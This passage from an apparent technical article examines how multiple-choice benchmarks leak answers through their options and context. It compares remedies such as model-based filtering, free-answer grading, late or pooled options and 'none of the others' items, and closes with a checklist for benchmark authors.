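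Filtering can also go too far. If authors drop every four-option item that a matcher solves, the option with the most overlap is always wrong in the items that remain. Anyone who notices this can rule out that option and guess among the other three, scoring 33% instead of 25%. It would be better to stop filtering when the matcher's score falls to chance. If it solves 70 of 100 items, the authors can keep the 30 it misses and 10 that it solves, so that it scores 10 out of 40. This removes 60 items, which is a good reason to try rewording first.

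### A filter built with one model

A language model can serve as the filter instead of a simple program, and should catch subtler clues. Ovcharov tried this on the Ukrainian judges' examination, showing Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options of each item, in eight random orders, and dropping the items it got right at least five times. This left 8,128 of the 11,990 items. Haiku scored 20.4% on those with the question still hidden, below the 25% expected from guessing.

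Stronger models could still answer some of the remaining items without seeing the question. GPT-5.6 answered 51.5% of them correctly, Gemini 3.1 Pro 49.3%, GPT-5.4 34.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 32.0%. The other 14 models that had played no part in the filtering scored within about 3 points of what they would get from their preference for certain answer letters alone. A benchmark author who had tested only those 14 would have concluded that the filter worked.

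The questions had been public since July 2024, so the strong models might have memorised them. Ovcharov tested this by hiding a distractor and asking models to reproduce it. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the exact wording in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%, which suggests some exposure to the questions. But they did no better on those items when answering without the question, so memory doesn't seem to explain their scores. It's more likely that they know enough law to tell a real rule from an invented one.

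The filter found real leaks. On a sample of the items it discarded, 11 of 12 other models scored between 52% and 79% without the question. It missed other leaks, so Ovcharov recommends filtering with several models from different companies and accepting that fewer items will remain.

Replacing the distractors worked no better. Ovcharov used the correct answers to other questions, so that every option was real law. Sonnet's score without the question fell from 38.6% to 16.8%, well below chance. The options still held a clue, because a test-taker who avoided the ones Sonnet picks would do better than by guessing.

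The experiment doesn't test leakage through the context, because its items have none, but its main lesson probably still applies. A filter that matches strings would keep items with a paraphrased key, and a model that understands the paraphrase could still exploit them. There is also some evidence from QuALITY, a benchmark with passages. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, removed the 49.7% of its questions that at least two of three models could answer without the article. Qwen3-8B, which wasn't used in the filtering, scored 33% on the remaining questions without the article, somewhat above the 25% expected from guessing.

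### Options that only point to statements

Ovcharov found one benchmark, LEXam, on which models did no better than guessing when the question was hidden. It contains 1,655 four-option questions from Swiss law exams. Each question lists several numbered statements, and the options are combinations such as "i and iii". GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8% without the question, compared with 25% expected from guessing. With the question, they scored 80.8% and 64.2%. An option like "i and iii" has no legal content, so a model can't judge whether it sounds like real law.

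This format does not protect against leakage through the context. Suppose the wind question listed (i) electricity production, (ii) erosion prevention, (iii) transfer of electrons and (iv) reduce acidity of food, with the options "i only", "ii only" and so on. The model could match the four statements to the facts just as it matched the options. A check that uses only the context and options would miss the problem, because the leaking words are now in the question. Authors who use this format need to run the matcher on the statements.

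### Asking for a free answer

A model can't match options to the context if it never sees them. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) proposes removing the options from existing benchmarks. The model sees only the question and writes an answer, and a second language model decides whether that answer matches the reference answer. The resulting grades agree with human grades better than either multiple-choice scores or grades from a model without the reference answer do. The change also alters the ranking of several models.

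Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) give the clearest evidence of how much difference the options make, in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*. They tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, letting the models reason either with the options or from the question alone. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters generally scored 30 to 40 points higher with the options. OpenAI's o3 depended less on them. It scored 77.3% without options, so it can't have gained more than 23 points.

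Some gain is inevitable, since a model that doesn't know the answer can guess. Raman and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score that guessing alone would explain:

excess = multiple-choice score − (free score + (100% − free score) / number of options)

If a model scores 60% on free answers and 90% with four options, guessing on the questions it missed would raise its score to 70%, and the other 20 points are excess. Nearly every model had a positive excess. Only part of it comes from models working out an answer first and then choosing the nearest option. Reasoning models did this on about 23% of the questions they got right only with the options.

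These gains don't measure answer-option leakage, because most of the 15 benchmarks have no supporting text. A model can also use the options to check a calculation or rule out absurd answers. Strict grading may explain some of the gap too, since a program graded the free answers and could have rejected correct ones that were worded unexpectedly.

Strict grading can greatly lower free-answer scores. Piercy and colleagues had two language models grade Gemini 3.6 Flash's free answers on the video benchmark EgoSchema. One judge accepted 22.6% and the other 30.2%, while the multiple-choice score was 80.6%. But when another model matched the same free answers to the nearest option, 73.9% were right. Most of the apparent gap on this benchmark therefore came from how strictly the judges compared the answers with the reference.

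Many questions also don't work without their options. Raman and colleagues filtered MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 exam questions with up to ten options each, by removing questions that referred to the options or stopped in mid-sentence, which left 7,130. The wind question would pass this filter, but people also harness wind for sailing, drying clothes and flying kites, and a grader with only "electricity production" as its reference might mark these answers wrong.

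A model can still copy a free-form answer from the context. The two gold facts mention only one use of wind, so a model can copy "producing electricity" without connecting it to the heating of air, much as Flan-T5 may have copied its answers on Bamboogle. To prevent this, the text needs to include several plausible answers of the same kind, which is the same remedy as mentioning every option in a multiple-choice item.

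Changing only the option labels does not stop matching. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) replaced the letters in front of the options with identical dashes, asked models to write out the chosen option in full, and used a similarity program to identify it. This made scores less sensitive to the order of the options, but the models still saw the options beside the context and could match the two.

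### Showing the options late

A compromise is to let the model reason before showing it the options, which keeps the simple grading of multiple choice. Raman and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice scores remain a good guide to a model's ability if it reasons only before it sees the options. They could enforce this with ordinary models by asking for a single letter at the end. Most reasoning models start reasoning again as soon as they see the options, so the separation is incomplete for them. The Qwen3 models were an exception because the researchers could switch off the models' reasoning for the last step.

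Piercy and colleagues tried late options with three systems that search a video step by step. Each system completed its search with only the question, and the researchers then restored the saved search, showed the options and forced a choice. Across six benchmarks, scores were within 3.4 points of those in ordinary multiple choice. On EgoSchema, one of the systems, Gaia, scored 80.8% with late options and 81.0% when it had them from the start.

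The options therefore helped mostly when the system chose its answer, not during the search. This limits how much the method can reduce leakage. Withholding the options until after the search stops a model from using their words to search the context, but the model can still match the options to the context if it remains in the prompt. The systems in this test could still see everything they had found when they chose an answer.

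With text, authors could go further and remove the gold facts before the last step, leaving the model with only the question, the options and its own written answer. The model could then no longer compare the options with the facts, although it might already have copied the relevant phrase into its answer. A separate model could also match the written answer to the options. In the video tests, this usually gave lower scores than having the original system choose, partly because the matching model sometimes did not pick an option.

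### One pool of answers for several questions

Eltahir and colleagues keep the options visible but mix together the options from several questions. In their version of QuALITY, a model reads an article, five questions and a shuffled list of all 20 options, and assigns a different option to each question. The chance of guessing all five correctly falls from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 1,860,480 (20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16).

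Pooling the answer options from all five questions would make even a complete leak less useful. Suppose only the key to each question occurs in the passage. A matcher that sees the questions separately gets all of them right without reading them. With pooled options, it can still separate the 5 keys from the 15 distractors, but it can't tell which key belongs to which question. Assigning the keys at random gets one question right on average, or 20%, and all five right once in 120 tries. A model could do better by comparing each question with the sentences around each key, so pooling still leaves the weaker shortcut of finding the sentence that resembles the question.

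The effect on real models varied widely. On QuALITY, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 95.5% to 92.3%, while Qwen2.5-7B fell from 70.4% to 46.7%. Eltahir and colleagues attribute the losses to models' reliance on elimination, because in ordinary multiple choice a model can succeed by rejecting three weak options without recognising the right one. Leakage can't explain much of the loss, because a matcher scores barely above chance on QuALITY.

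The longer list of options didn't cause the lower scores either. When the researchers replaced every wrong option with a correct answer to a question about another article, five open models averaged 84.2%, compared with 75.8% in ordinary multiple choice and 59.6% in the normal pool. Answers borrowed from other questions are evidently easy to reject once a model has the right text, so QASC's distractors may be too easy as well.

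Pooling options requires no new questions, but an option written for one question may also answer another. When three models screened 1,500 QuALITY questions, at least two models flagged a second possible answer for 113 of them (7.5%). Pooling is harder with QASC because its questions don't share a passage. A researcher could put the facts of five items into one context and pool their options. The items should come from different seed facts, because an answer to one question about what wind can do might well answer another.

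### "None of the others" as the correct answer

*None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) replaces the correct option with "None of the other answers", which becomes the right choice, and keeps the distractors. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions in 57 subjects, about fifteen models from 2023 to early 2025 lost an average of 57% of their accuracy. OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 89% to 65%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 40% and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 66% to 9%.

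Sánchez Salido and colleagues take the losses as a sign that models rely on memory, since the new answer, "none of the others", is unconnected to anything they have read about the question. But GPT-3.5 Turbo scored below the 25% or so expected from random guessing, so it must have been avoiding the new option. The researchers suggest that this is because exams often include "none of the others" but it is seldom correct. Their test therefore mixes a failure to reject the distractors with a reluctance to choose this particular answer.

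Raman and colleagues used a fairer version. With four options, the phrase replaced the key in a quarter of the items and a random distractor in the rest, so it was right no more often than any other option. Given only the options, reasoning models still chose it 55.8% of the time and other models 30.1%. The reasoning models apparently treated the items as trick questions. DeepSeek R1 70B chose the phrase more accurately when it was also given the question. It chose the phrase in 58% of the items where the phrase was correct, and was right 85% of the time when it chose the phrase.

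Replacing the correct option with "none of the others" doesn't by itself stop matching on leaky items. If it replaces "electricity production" in the wind item, no remaining option appears in the facts. A program could solve both the original and the changed item without any inference by choosing the option that appears in the text, or "none of the others" if no option does. The replacement is useful only when the context also mentions the distractors.

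A summary of the published version of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* reports that the wrong option a model chooses is often misleading about the mistake it made. Benchmark authors who write a distractor to catch a particular error should therefore read some of the model's free-form answers before concluding that it made that error.

### A checklist

For authors of a new benchmark:

- Run the matcher baseline on the exact context that models will see. If the options point to numbered statements, run it on the statements.
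- Mention all the options about equally often and in similar roles, and link at least one distractor to the bridge term.
- If you paraphrase or anonymise, do the same to every option.
- Filter with several models, then test the remaining items with a stronger model that took no part. Stop when the matcher is at chance, not at zero.
- Have people answer the finished items, to find second correct answers and items that no longer make sense.

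For researchers who reuse a benchmark with its gold facts:

- Repeat the matcher baseline with the facts included, even if the benchmark passed its original checks.
- Report scores without the facts, and with the facts and options but no question.
- Report accuracy separately for items in which the key is the only option that appears in the facts.
- Add facts that mention the distractors, or pool several items, and compare the scores with those on the original items.
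- State which text the model saw, and whether it saw the options before or after reasoning.
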